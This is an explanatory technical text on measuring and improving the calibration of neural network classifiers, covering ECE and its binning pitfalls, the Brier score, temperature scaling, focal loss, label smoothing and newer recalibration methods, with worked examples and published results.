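| | LeNet | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 44.92 | 27.83 |
| ECE (%) | 4.85 | 16.53 |
| MCE (%) | 10.25 | 35.50 |
| NLL | 1.66 | 1.50 |

ResNet-110 made 2,783 mistakes. If it was overconfident in every bin, that was about 1,650 more than its confidences implied. LeNet made 4,492 mistakes, at most 485 more than its confidences implied. ResNet-110, the newer network, is more accurate, but its confidence is a much worse guide to how often it is right.

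The networks differ in depth, width and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible for the gap in calibration error. Guo and colleagues varied them separately in other experiments.

### Low calibration error in accurate networks

Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of 19 pairs of network and dataset. The datasets included photographs of birds and cars, news articles and film reviews. The ECE ranged from 0.44% to 16.53% and was mostly between 4% and 10%, but all four modern networks tested on CIFAR-100 were above 10%.

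Only two pairs had an ECE below 1%: a 152-layer ResNet on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs (0.44%), and a text classifier on Reuters news stories (0.85%). Both made few mistakes, with error rates of 1.98% and 2.97% respectively. Guo and colleagues point out that their ratios of ECE to error were similar to those of other pairs. The ratio was 0.22 for SVHN and 0.29 for Reuters, and ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 for the other pairs.

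The error rate limits the ECE of an overconfident classifier. Confidence is never above 1, so a bin with 99% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.01, and the average gap over all bins can't exceed the error rate. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 1 to every one of 10,000 photographs and is wrong on 100. Its ECE is only 0.01, far below ResNet-110's 0.165, yet its confidence can't help find the mistakes because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

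The SVHN network shows a milder version of this. Its ECE was 0.44% but its MCE was 19.36%, so confidence and accuracy differed by about 19 percentage points in at least one bin. That bin can't have held more than about 2.3% of the predictions, or 590 of the 26,032 test images, or it alone would have pushed the ECE above 0.44%. Anyone interested in rare, confident mistakes should therefore look at the error rate and the mistakes themselves as well as the ECE.

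The MCE isn't a reliable substitute. If a bin's only prediction is wrong and has a confidence of 0.9, the bin's gap is 0.9, however well calibrated the classifier is elsewhere. Guo and colleagues warn that the MCE is very sensitive to the choice of bins and less suited to small test sets. In one of their experiments on film reviews, recalibration cut the ECE from 6.71% to 2.56% while the MCE rose from 27.85% to 44.75%.

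### How the bins affect the result

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin. In the example with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, ten bins give an ECE of 0.10. With two bins, split at 0.5, all the predictions fall into the upper one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, because positive and negative gaps in the same bin cancel when they are averaged. They also constructed, for any choice of bins, a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

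The effect also appears in real networks. Kumar and colleagues used 20,000 images to recalibrate VGG16, an image network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 other images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as large with more bins, a statistically significant increase. These figures are root-mean-square gaps, which give large gaps more weight than the ECE does, but the ECE showed the same pattern.

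Narrow bins, by contrast, contain few predictions, so their accuracy varies by chance, and each chance deviation, upwards or downwards, adds to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences as the test set of 1,000 would have an ECE of about 0.009 on average instead of 0. With 100 predictions in the same proportions, it would be about 0.03. A small test set can therefore make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate of the ECE has to account for the errors from both sampling and cancellation.

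Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction that meteorologists developed. In a bin with n predictions and accuracy a, chance makes the squared gap too large by about a(1 − a)/n on average, so the correction subtracts an estimate of this amount. In the test set of 1,000, the squared gap at confidence 0.55 is 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance, and the correction subtracts about all of it. At 0.99, the squared gap is 0.0016, which could not easily be due to chance, and the correction subtracts only 0.00006.

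Equal-width bins also work poorly for networks that are confident most of the time, because one or two bins then usually determine most of the ECE. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* and propose bins with equal numbers of predictions instead. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), Roelofs and colleagues later found that such bins give less biased estimates, and suggested using as many as possible, provided that accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

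*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that no number of bins is best for every dataset. Some researchers therefore avoid bins and estimate accuracy at each confidence level from predictions with similar confidence, giving the closest ones the most weight.

*V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the calibration error by fitting a function that corrects the classifier's probabilities. The paper proves that, for the average absolute gap, the function only has to adjust each probability in the right direction, even if the corrected value is wrong. Getting the direction wrong for some predictions causes an error proportional to how miscalibrated those predictions are, so mistakes on nearly calibrated ones hardly matter.

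### The classes below the top one

The ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The doctor needs the 10% to be accurate, but the ECE doesn't measure whether it is.

Nixon and colleagues calculated the calibration error separately for every class and averaged the results. They applied this measure to histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy found in its bin on held-out data. On ImageNet, histogram binning reduced the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but it reduced the class-by-class error only from 0.224 to 0.181. The ECE overstates the improvement because histogram binning adjusts almost the same quantity that the ECE measures.

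The choice of measure can also change which network looks best. Nixon and colleagues ranked ten networks per dataset by many versions of the calibration error, which differed in their bins, the classes they covered and how they averaged the gaps. The correlation between rankings, which would be 1 if all versions agreed, averaged roughly 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and was below 0.35 on MNIST. A small difference in ECE between two networks is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated, especially if a paper reports it for only one set of bins.

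### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if not. With N predictions, probabilities p_i and outcomes y_i:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

When the Brier score is applied to confidence, the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a mistake. At a confidence of 0.99, a right answer adds 0.0001 to the sum of squared differences and a mistake adds 0.98. The score for the test set of 1,000 is 0.0865, and lower is better.

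Like the NLL, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. But a good score doesn't necessarily mean good calibration, because the score is the sum of two parts. One is the squared calibration error. The other depends on how well the probabilities separate the cases where the event happens from those where it doesn't. When predictions fall into groups with the same confidence, the two parts are:

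calibration part = Σ share of group × (confidence − accuracy)²

separation part = Σ share of group × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

In the test set of 1,000, the calibration part is 0.0025 and the separation part is 0.0840. The separation part is small when each group is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The classifier that always gives 0.88 and is right 88% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration part is 0, but its separation part is 0.1056. Its Brier score is therefore worse than the overconfident classifier's.

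The NLL mixes the two in the same way. ResNet-110 had a lower NLL than LeNet (1.50 against 1.66) despite its much larger calibration error, because it is better at telling the 100 classes apart. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) conclude in *h-calibration* that scoring rules of this kind do not measure calibration directly. These rules are still useful alongside the ECE, since the classifier that gave a confidence of 1 to all its answers would have a low ECE but an infinite NLL.

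### How temperature scaling works

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of recalibrating a network after training. The simplest was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 moves the outputs closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. In the introduction's example, with logits of 6, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit, a temperature of 2 halved the logits and lowered the confidence in "cat" from 0.98 to 0.84. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too.

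To choose T, one takes labelled examples that the network did not see in training and finds the value with the lowest NLL. The network's weights stay fixed. Suppose that 100 held-out photographs all have the logits 6, 2 and 0, and that 84 show cats, 12 show dogs and 4 show rabbits:

| Temperature | Confidence in "cat" | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

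Going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the loss on each cat from 0.02 to 0.17, but lowers it from 4.02 to 2.17 on each dog and from 6.02 to 3.17 on each rabbit. The total loss falls because the decrease on the 16 mistakes is larger than the increase on the 84 right answers. At T = 3 the total loss rises again, because the further increase on the right answers outweighs the further decrease on the mistakes.

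Temperature scaling can't lower the network's confidence only on its mistakes. If a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat both produce these logits, the network's confidence in "cat" falls to 0.84 for both, because their logits are identical.

If the test set of 1,000 has two classes, and a held-out set has the same accuracy at each confidence, the best temperature is about 1.57. It lowers confidences of 0.99 to 0.95, 0.80 to 0.71 and 0.55 to 0.53, and reduces the ECE from 0.047 to 0.004. Mean confidence falls from 0.76 to 0.72 on mistakes and from 0.95 to 0.91 on right answers.

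Choosing T to minimise the NLL doesn't guarantee the lowest calibration error. Nixon and colleagues found that the NLL and calibration error were lowest at different temperatures for a network on CIFAR-100. Clarté and colleagues proposed choosing the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this works about as well as minimising the NLL, and sometimes better on artificial data.

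### Results in 2017

Temperature scaling reduced ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and its MCE from 35.5% to 4.74%. A selection of Guo and colleagues' other results shows where it helped less:

| Dataset | Network | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 |
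| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 |
| SVHN | ResNet-152 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Averaged word vectors | 8.02 | 4.11 |
| Reuters | Averaged word vectors | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The Reuters classifier was the only one that didn't improve. Its ECE was already below 1%, and its test set had only 2,189 documents, so the small increase could be due to chance.

The drop in NLL after temperature scaling shows how much of the loss came from miscalibration. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the NLL fell from 1.50 to 1.04, while for LeNet it fell only from 1.664 to 1.656. After recalibration, ResNet-110 was better than LeNet on all four measures in the earlier table.

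More flexible methods did worse than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 adjustable numbers, which Guo and colleagues fitted to 5,000 held-out images. For ResNet-110, the ECE rose to 25.49% and the test error rose from 27.83% to 38.77%, because matrix scaling overfitted the held-out images. Vector scaling, which has a separate factor and constant for each class, reached an ECE of 1.32%. Its fitted factors were nearly the same for every class, so it was almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the miscalibration of these networks is a simple distortion that one number can mostly correct.

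Histogram binning reduced ResNet-110's ECE to 2.66% but raised its test error to 34.78%. It adjusts each class's probability separately, so the class with the highest probability can change.

By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated network with ResNet-110's accuracy would show an ECE of around 1% by chance on 10,000 images with 15 bins, so we can't tell from the measured 1.26% how much miscalibration is left. Kumar and colleagues argue that networks recalibrated by scaling methods are less calibrated than reported, because measuring with 15 bins can miss part of the error. They propose scaling the confidences and then replacing each one with the average of its bin. The network can then output only a limited number of different confidences, so one can check the accuracy at each.

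Even so, the drop from 16.53% to 1.26% is far too large to be an effect of the bins, which were the same before and after. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy did shrink, although smaller errors may remain at some confidence levels or in some classes.

### What later theory explains

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling back to Cox, who used the same formula in 1958 to test whether a two-class model's probabilities were calibrated. Their May 2026 paper collects and proves several properties of the method that users had mostly taken for granted.

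The best temperature is easy to find because the NLL on the held-out data, plotted against 1/T, has a single minimum as long as the network makes at least one mistake on those data. If it makes none, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches 0, and temperature scaling pushes every confidence towards 1. With a small held-out set, an accurate network may well make no mistakes by luck, and recalibration would then make it more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing temperatures below 1, or adding a small penalty.

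Raising the temperature T always makes a classifier's outputs for an input more uncertain, unless they were all equal already. The confidence falls, and so does every other reasonable measure of how concentrated the outputs are. Someone who has only the probabilities, not the logits, can still recalibrate them by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove that no other linear method is guaranteed to keep the predicted classes. If the new logits are weighted sums of the old ones plus constants, as in matrix scaling, and the top class must stay the same for every input, the method can only multiply all the logits by one positive number and add the same amount to each. Adding the same amount doesn't change the softmax. A more flexible method must therefore be nonlinear or risk changing some answers.

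This helps explain why temperature scaling is hard to beat, but not why it works so well. Even in very simple cases, the best correction is usually nonlinear, and Mattei and Loureiro call the question wide open. They also discuss why training on the NLL doesn't already produce calibrated probabilities, a question from the introduction. A likely reason is that training fits millions of weights to the training data, while recalibration fits a single number to new data and can hardly overfit. They add that this is probably not the full explanation, because the theory of simpler models shows that calibration doesn't always get worse with more weights.

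### Newer recalibration methods

*Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) says that temperature scaling performs consistently well on the ECE and remains a preferred method. Its rivals are mainly limited by the small amount of held-out data, as matrix scaling was in 2017. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, explains that the held-out set is usually much smaller than the training set, so the correction has to be simple. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase to the data instead of a smooth curve, can correct more kinds of distortion, but *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that its results vary more when the held-out set is small.

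In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) add penalties to matrix scaling to constrain its many weights. They report substantial gains over the usual versions of temperature, vector and matrix scaling. If these gains hold up, matrix scaling failed in 2017 more because of how people fitted it than because of the method itself.

*Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) sets hard upper and lower limits on the softmax outputs, chosen by minimising the loss on held-out data. Suppose the upper limit is 0.9 and there is effectively no lower limit. For the logits 6, 2 and 0, "cat" would get 0.9 instead of 0.98. "Dog" and "rabbit" would share the remaining 0.1 in the same ratio as before, getting 0.088 and 0.012. A confidence of 0.7 would stay the same, whereas a temperature of 2 would lower it too.

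They tested the method on four datasets, with ten runs each:

| Dataset | ECE before (%) | With limits (%) | With temperature (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 21.51 | 8.56 | 2.60 | 2.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.84 | 5.98 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.95 | 12.04 | 6.23 | 5.75 |
| ImageNet | 5.60 | 5.60 | 3.77 | 3.75 |

Limits alone were much less effective than a temperature. Adding them to a temperature helped a little on TinyImageNet, but the differences on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were smaller than the variation between runs. With bins of equal size, the combination was slightly worse than the temperature alone on CIFAR-100 (1.46% against 1.35%). On ImageNet the limits alone had no effect because the network, a vision transformer, was slightly underconfident, and limits that are the same for all classes can't raise the top probability. An upper limit also gives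 the same confidence to every answer that reaches it, so confidence can't be used to tell right answers from mistakes at the limit.

Huang and colleagues change the goal of recalibration rather than the form of the correction. They call a classifier h-calibrated if, for every input, the probability it gives to any set of classes is within h of the true probability given the network's features, such as its logits. Ordinary calibration only requires the probabilities to be right on average over all inputs that get the same output. The new definition is stricter, but it allows a known amount of error, which suits real networks because none is perfectly calibrated.

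Nobody can observe the true probability for a single input, since each input usually has only one label. Huang and colleagues therefore prove that their definition is equivalent to a condition on groups of predictions. In any group where the predictions give nearly the same probability to some event, say about 0.3, the average true probability must also be close to 0.3. Huang and colleagues estimate this average from the labels in a large group, and use such estimates to derive a loss function for training the correction.

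The h-calibration paper argues that the NLL is less suitable for this purpose because it compares each prediction with a single label. A photograph labelled "car" may also show a road, but the loss treats "car" as the only correct label, which encourages overconfidence. In the paper's experiments, h-calibration had the lowest average error across the calibration measures used. That is a good result on standard benchmarks, but it comes from the method's inventors, and temperature scaling has had many more independent tests.

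All these methods learn their correction from held-out data, and Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test data come from the same source. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) points out that such corrections can get worse when the inputs change. For instance, a temperature fitted to clear photographs may be too low for blurred ones, because the network makes more mistakes on them than on the held-out photographs.

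## How training raises confidence on mistakes

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) studied how a network becomes overconfident during training. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), they measured its NLL separately on the test images it classified correctly and on those it got wrong.

The network was a ResNet-50 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

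After the first drop in the learning rate, the average test NLL rose markedly. The NLL of the correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole rise came from the misclassified ones. The ECE on the test images rose too.

Mukhoti and colleagues show these curves only as plots, but they give test results for four epochs. They chose the first three by results on separate validation images, and the fourth is the end of training:

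| Epoch | Reason for choice | Mistakes in 10,000 | ECE (%) | Excess mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | Lowest validation ECE | 734 | 1.69 | 169 |
| 153 | Lowest validation NLL | 669 | 2.28 | 228 |
| 344 | Lowest validation error | 500 | 4.46 | 446 |
| 350 | End of training | 495 | 4.35 | 435 |

The last column is the ECE multiplied by 10,000. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, this is how many more mistakes it made than its confidences implied. By the end of training the network made 495 mistakes, a third fewer than at epoch 151, but its confidences implied only about 60.

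The average loss on mistakes may rise partly because the network starts getting some of the easier images right late in training, so the remaining mistakes are on harder ones. This can't explain the rise in the NLL of the whole test set, because that set stays the same. Between epochs 153 and 350 the number of mistakes fell by a quarter, so the average loss per mistake must have grown by more than a third for the overall NLL to rise.

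At the end of training, the test NLL was 0.41. Nearly all the right answers had a confidence of at least 0.99, and therefore a loss of at most 0.01, so most of the 0.41 came from the mistakes. This puts the average loss on a mistake between 7 and 8.3. Giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 would have given a loss of only 2.3.

The network's confidence was at least 0.99 on 95.93% of the test images, and 3.28% of these answers were wrong. That is about 315 mistakes, while a calibrated classifier would make at most 96 at this confidence. These were 64% of the network's mistakes, so its median confidence on mistakes was above 0.99.

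### Why training enlarges the logits

Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can't reduce its training error, but it can still reduce its cross-entropy. The cross-entropy on an image reaches zero only if the labeled class gets a probability of exactly 1, which would require an infinite gap between the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens the gaps and lowers the cross-entropy without changing any answer.

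The weights of the last layer produce the logits for every input, so making these weights larger also enlarges the logits of test images that the network gets wrong. The following example has two classes:

| | Logit gap | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in training | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| Same answer, logits tripled | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Mistake in testing | 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
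| Same mistake, logits tripled | 3 | 0.95 | 3.05 |

If tripling the logits lowers the loss by 0.124 on each right answer and raises it by 1.74 on each mistake, it lowers the average loss as long as there are at least 14 right answers per mistake. A second tripling would lower the loss by only 0.002 on each right answer and raise it by 5.95 on each mistake, so it would lower the average loss only if there were at least about 2,400 right answers per mistake.

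When a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its logits lowers the training negative log-likelihood (NLL). On a test set where it gets 5% wrong, there are 19 right answers per mistake, so scaling up the logits can lower the average loss at first. Further scaling raises it, because the loss on right answers is already near zero while the loss on mistakes keeps growing. The test NLL can therefore fall early in training and rise later, while the training NLL falls throughout.

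Mukhoti and colleagues found signs of this process in their network. It classified every training image correctly by epoch 300, but over the last 50 epochs its confidence on some of these images still rose enough to put them in the highest of 25 confidence bins. On the test images, its outputs became more concentrated on a single class throughout training, whether its answers were right or wrong.

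If training has multiplied all the logits by the same factor, dividing them by a temperature equal to that factor reverses the change exactly. The best temperature for this network was 2.5, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.35% to 1.35%. Training also changes the logits in less uniform ways, which no single temperature can undo.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

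Guo and colleagues connected overconfidence with overfitting in 2017. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, first varying the number of layers with 64 filters (small pattern detectors) in each, then varying the number of filters with 14 layers. Larger networks could be more accurate, but their ECE was substantially higher. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) tested batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training and makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a 6-layer network improved accuracy slightly but made calibration worse, at both low and high learning rates.

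The fourth factor was weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training. When Guo and colleagues increased the weight decay on a 110-layer ResNet, the ECE kept falling well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay only for accuracy therefore tends to leave it too low for good calibration.

The growth of logits could explain some of these results. A larger network can fit its training images more easily, and after that only higher confidence lowers the loss. Weight decay directly opposes large weights. But Guo and colleagues say they can't claim causality, and they found it hard to pinpoint how batch normalisation affects the predictions. The experiments link these design choices to a higher ECE but don't show what inside the network raises it, because a deeper network, for example, also differs in its accuracy and in how closely it fits the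 training data.

Guo and colleagues also tracked the test error and NLL of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, using stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. Both measures dropped when the learning rate fell at epoch 250. For the rest of training, the NLL got worse as the network's probabilities overfitted, even though the test error improved from 29% to 27%.

A developer who wants the most accurate network would keep training through this period and end up with worse probabilities. Stopping early avoids this but makes the network less accurate. In the experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, stopping at epoch 151 instead of 350 would have cut the ECE from 4.35% to 1.69% but raised the test error from 4.95% to 7.34%.

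### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed changing the loss instead. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for finding objects in images, multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the network gets better at it. If p is the probability of the recorded class,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

The developer chooses γ (gamma), and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3, an example with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.0001 instead of 0.105, while one with p = 0.1 has a loss of 1.68 instead of 2.30.

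The gradient of the loss determines how strongly an example changes the weights. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that, for the last layer, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

This gives the following values:

| Probability of the recorded class | Factor with γ = 1 | Factor with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
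| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.000004 |

Under focal loss, examples with a low probability on the recorded class change the weights slightly more than they do under cross-entropy. Examples with a high probability hardly change them, which removes most of the pressure to enlarge the logits further. Consistent with this, the last-layer weights were larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy early in training, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250.

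Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks with a fixed γ of 1, 2 or 3, and with a γ that depended on the example. In their preferred version, γ was 5 while the recorded class had a probability below 0.2, and 3 otherwise. They warned that with a γ of 7 or more, the gradient almost vanishes when that probability is only about 0.5, so training would stop before the network had learned to separate the classes.

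### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the target probabilities. Normally the recorded class has a target of 1 and all others have 0. Label smoothing takes a small share α from the recorded class and divides it equally among the others. With ten classes and α = 0.05, the recorded class has a target of 0.95 and each of the others has about 0.0056.

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite logit gap, so training no longer pushes the logits ever further apart. With two classes and α = 0.05, the best gap is 2.94, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95. Increasing the gap from 2 to 6, as in the earlier example, lowers the ordinary loss from 0.127 to 0.002 but raises the smoothed loss from 0.227 to 0.302.

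Label smoothing limits confidence on mistakes, but also on answers where higher confidence is justified. If a network is right 99.9% of the time on some easy kind of image, a confidence of 0.95 is too low. Focal loss has no fixed target below 1, since it is still lowest at a probability of 1, but it makes the probability rise very slowly as it nears 1.

### Effects on right answers and mistakes

Mukhoti and colleagues compared these losses on several image and text datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table shows each ECE (in %), followed by the temperature that minimised ECE on validation data. A temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence and one below 1 indicates underconfidence.

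| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 4.35 (2.5) | 2.96 (0.9) | 1.55 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 17.52 (2.1) | 7.81 (1.1) | 4.50 (1.1) |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 15.32 (1.4) | 15.23 (0.7) | 1.76 (1.0) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 17.92 (3.4) | 4.79 (1.1) | 6.92 (1.5) |
| Film reviews, two classes | 7.37 (1.8) | 4.84 (1.2) | 9.19 (0.7) |

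The test errors with focal loss were within 1.3 percentage points of those with cross-entropy on all five datasets. In most cases, the networks trained with focal loss were still slightly better calibrated after recalibration. On CIFAR-100, for example, the ECE with the best temperature was 2.0% with focal loss and 3.42% with cross-entropy.

Label smoothing and focal loss also reduced calibration error in an English-to-German translation model. The ECE was 10.16% with cross-entropy, 3.25% with label smoothing and 1.69% with focal loss (γ = 1), and translation quality was almost the same with all three.

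For the CIFAR-10 networks, the published percentages allow a rough count of the right answers and mistakes that had a confidence of at least 0.99:

| Training and recalibration | Right answers at 0.99 or above | Mistakes at 0.99 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9,278 (98%) | 315 (64%) |
| Cross-entropy with temperature | 731 (8%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Focal loss | 4,611 (49%) | 20 (4%) |
| Focal loss with temperature | 1,426 (15%) | 1 (0.2%) |

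Focal loss removed nearly all the mistakes from this range, along with half the right answers. About 20 of the 4,631 answers that remained were mistakes. A calibrated classifier could make up to 46, so the network was not overconfident in this range.

Applying a temperature to the cross-entropy network moved even more mistakes below 0.99, but it left only 8% of the right answers above that level. Mukhoti and colleagues consider this an advantage of focal loss, which needs only a small temperature correction and so keeps more right answers at high confidence. The difference matters if, for example, a hospital accepts answers above 0.99 without review. It matters less if the hospital can choose its own threshold, because a temperature changes the order of the confidences much less than their values.

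The paper also shows four photographs that the networks misclassified. The cross-entropy network's confidence on them was between 0.987 and 0.9999, and the focal loss network's was between 0.42 and 0.80. On four correctly classified photographs, both networks' confidence was above 0.99. These four make the focal loss network look more confident than it usually was when correct, since its confidence was 0.99 or more on only about half of its right answers.

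Mukhoti and colleagues don't report separate confidence figures for right answers and mistakes under label smoothing. Label smoothing lowers confidence on right answers too, so lower confidence on mistakes wouldn't by itself make the mistakes easier to find.

### Underconfidence

Two of the networks with a best temperature of 0.7 were clearly underconfident. On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing turned an overconfident network into an underconfident one with almost the same ECE. On the film reviews, focal loss raised the ECE from 7.37% to 9.19%. With a fixed γ of 3, the ECE was 16.05% and the best temperature was 0.5.

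This may be because focal loss, unlike cross-entropy, isn't a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probabilities doesn't always minimise it. Suppose there are two classes and 90% of the inputs of some kind belong to the first. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9, but focal loss is lowest at 0.77 with γ = 1 and at 0.65 with γ = 3.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that this doesn't apply when each training example has a single certain label, since the best probability is then 1 under both losses. But a network that can't fit every example separately has to give similar inputs similar probabilities, even when their labels differ. Focal loss then pushes those probabilities too low. If overfitting also pushes them too high, the two errors can partly cancel, and the network may end up well calibrated.

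One of the paper's experiments trained a logistic regression with two weights on artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped. With cross-entropy, the classifier's confidence on mistakes was almost always above 0.9. Focal loss (γ = 1) produced the same boundary between the classes but much lower confidence on mistakes, which the paper presents as an improvement. However, this confidence may have been too low, because when a tenth of the labels are wrong, even a calibrated classifier has a confidence of about 0.9 on points far from the boundary, including those with flipped labels.

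The best γ also varies with the network. In *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, Kimura and Naganuma (2024) trained several networks on CIFAR-100 with different values of γ. The ECE was lowest at a γ of about 3 or 4 for most of them, but at about 10 for a vision transformer. Mukhoti and colleagues had expected training to fail at such a high value. A low ECE doesn't rule out that failure, because a network that has learned little can still be calibrated.

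Kimura and Naganuma connect calibration with the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends as the weights change. A higher γ in focal loss always reduced the curvature, but the ECE got worse again when the curvature became too low. In a separate test with a small two-layer network on CIFAR-10, they added a curvature penalty to the cross-entropy, and stronger penalties gave a lower ECE. These results support a link between curvature and calibration, but they don't show that focal loss improves calibration by lowering curvature.

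### Socrates Loss and the cost in accuracy

*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi et al., 2026) introduces a loss meant to improve calibration during training without losing accuracy. The network gets an extra output for "unknown". One part of the loss works like focal loss. The other part pushes probability toward "unknown", but only when a wrong class has more probability than "unknown". For example, if the label is "cat" and the outputs are 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog, 0.1 for rabbit and 0.1 for unknown, the strength of the second part is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. If "unknown" had 0.3 and "dog" had 0.1, the strength would be zero.

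During training, the target for each example also moves gradually from the recorded label towards the network's own predictions, so the loss does not keep pushing the network towards complete certainty on hard examples.

The table gives accuracy and ECE (both in %), averaged over five runs, for networks trained from scratch. Food-101 is a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with temperature | Focal loss | Socrates Loss |
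|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.5 / 9.1 | 88.5 / 4.7 | 88.3 / 6.3 | 88.4 / 4.4 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 97.2 / 1.6 | 97.2 / 1.6 | 66.1 / 4.8 | 97.3 / 2.5 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 78.3 / 7.3 | 78.4 / 2.3 | 72.2 / 0.8 | 77.7 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.1 / 13.2 | 72.1 / 3.0 | 71.9 / 7.5 | 71.3 / 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 77.8 / 10.2 | 77.6 / 2.9 | 76.6 / 6.5 | 77.4 / 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 49.0 / 16.4 | 48.4 / 1.8 | 48.3 / 8.9 | 49.1 / 4.1 |

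Socrates Loss had a lower ECE than plain cross-entropy in five of the six cases, with an accuracy at most 0.8 percentage points lower. However, cross-entropy with a temperature had a lower ECE than Socrates Loss in three cases and about the same in a fourth. Socrates Loss was clearly better calibrated than cross-entropy with a temperature only on Food-101, where it was slightly less accurate.

Temperature scaling can't change a classifier's answers, yet some accuracies differ between the two cross-entropy columns. The columns therefore can't be based on exactly the same predictions, and small differences in the table deserve little weight.

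Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues give two reasons for improving calibration during training instead of only recalibrating afterwards. Recalibration requires extra labelled data, which may be scarce. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so further training on a new task doesn't start from a calibrated network.

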